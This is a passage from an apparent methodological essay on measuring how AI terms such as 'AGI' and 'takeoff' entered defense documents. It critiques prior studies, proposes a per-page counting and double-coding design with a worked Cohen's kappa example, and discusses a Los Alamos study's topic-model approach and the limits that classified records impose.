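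Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared just two essays from autumn 2024, Sam Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett found that both men deny being prophets while making prophecies, present AGI as the next stage of history, admit risks within an optimistic story, and imply that companies like their own are indispensable. Barkett attributes the resemblance partly to the similar position of the two companies. This explanation would be more persuasive with a comparison group, such as essays by executives whose companies do not build leading models.

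None of these studies measures how a term spread into defense documents or changed there. Pérez-Urbina and Barkett also say they did not study the effect on readers, so their results cannot show that a chief executive's essay persuaded an official.

A proper count would start with a complete list of documents from fixed categories, such as defense strategies, authorization acts, hearings and military journals, for every year from about 2010. It would include documents that never use the terms, and it would adjust for length. If "AGI" appears 4 times in a 500-page act and 8 times in a later act of 3,000 pages, the number of uses has doubled but the rate per page has fallen by two-thirds. Researchers would also need to record what the term means in each use, who is said to hold the advantage, and any source given. They would need to treat uses of "Super Intelligence" after September 29, 2026,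 separately.

At least two people should code each passage independently, because simple agreement can mislead when a meaning is rare. In military documents, nearly every "takeoff" involves an aircraft. Suppose two coders each assign the AI meaning to 2 percent of cases and agree 97 percent of the time. By chance alone they would agree about 96 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for this, is

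kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.23

A kappa of 0.23 is poor, despite the impressive 97 percent.

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory tried something similar when they searched presidential directives for nuclear signals to Moscow. *Assessing the Applicability of Natural Language Processing to Traditional Social Science Methodology* (LeMay, Lane and colleagues, 2025) compared human readers with a program that sorted the directives into 40 topics based on words that appear together. Both methods found relevant documents, but their results differed enough that the researchers called for more work before anyone relied on the program. The program would probably be worse at finding "recursive self-improvement", since a phrase that appears only a few times is unlikely to form its own topic.

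The Los Alamos team also had to stop at the Clinton administration because most later directives were still classified or awaiting review. A count of AI terms would have the same gap in the years that matter most. Researchers could report the share of known documents that remain secret and check how much their conclusions would change if those documents used the terms more or less often than the public ones.
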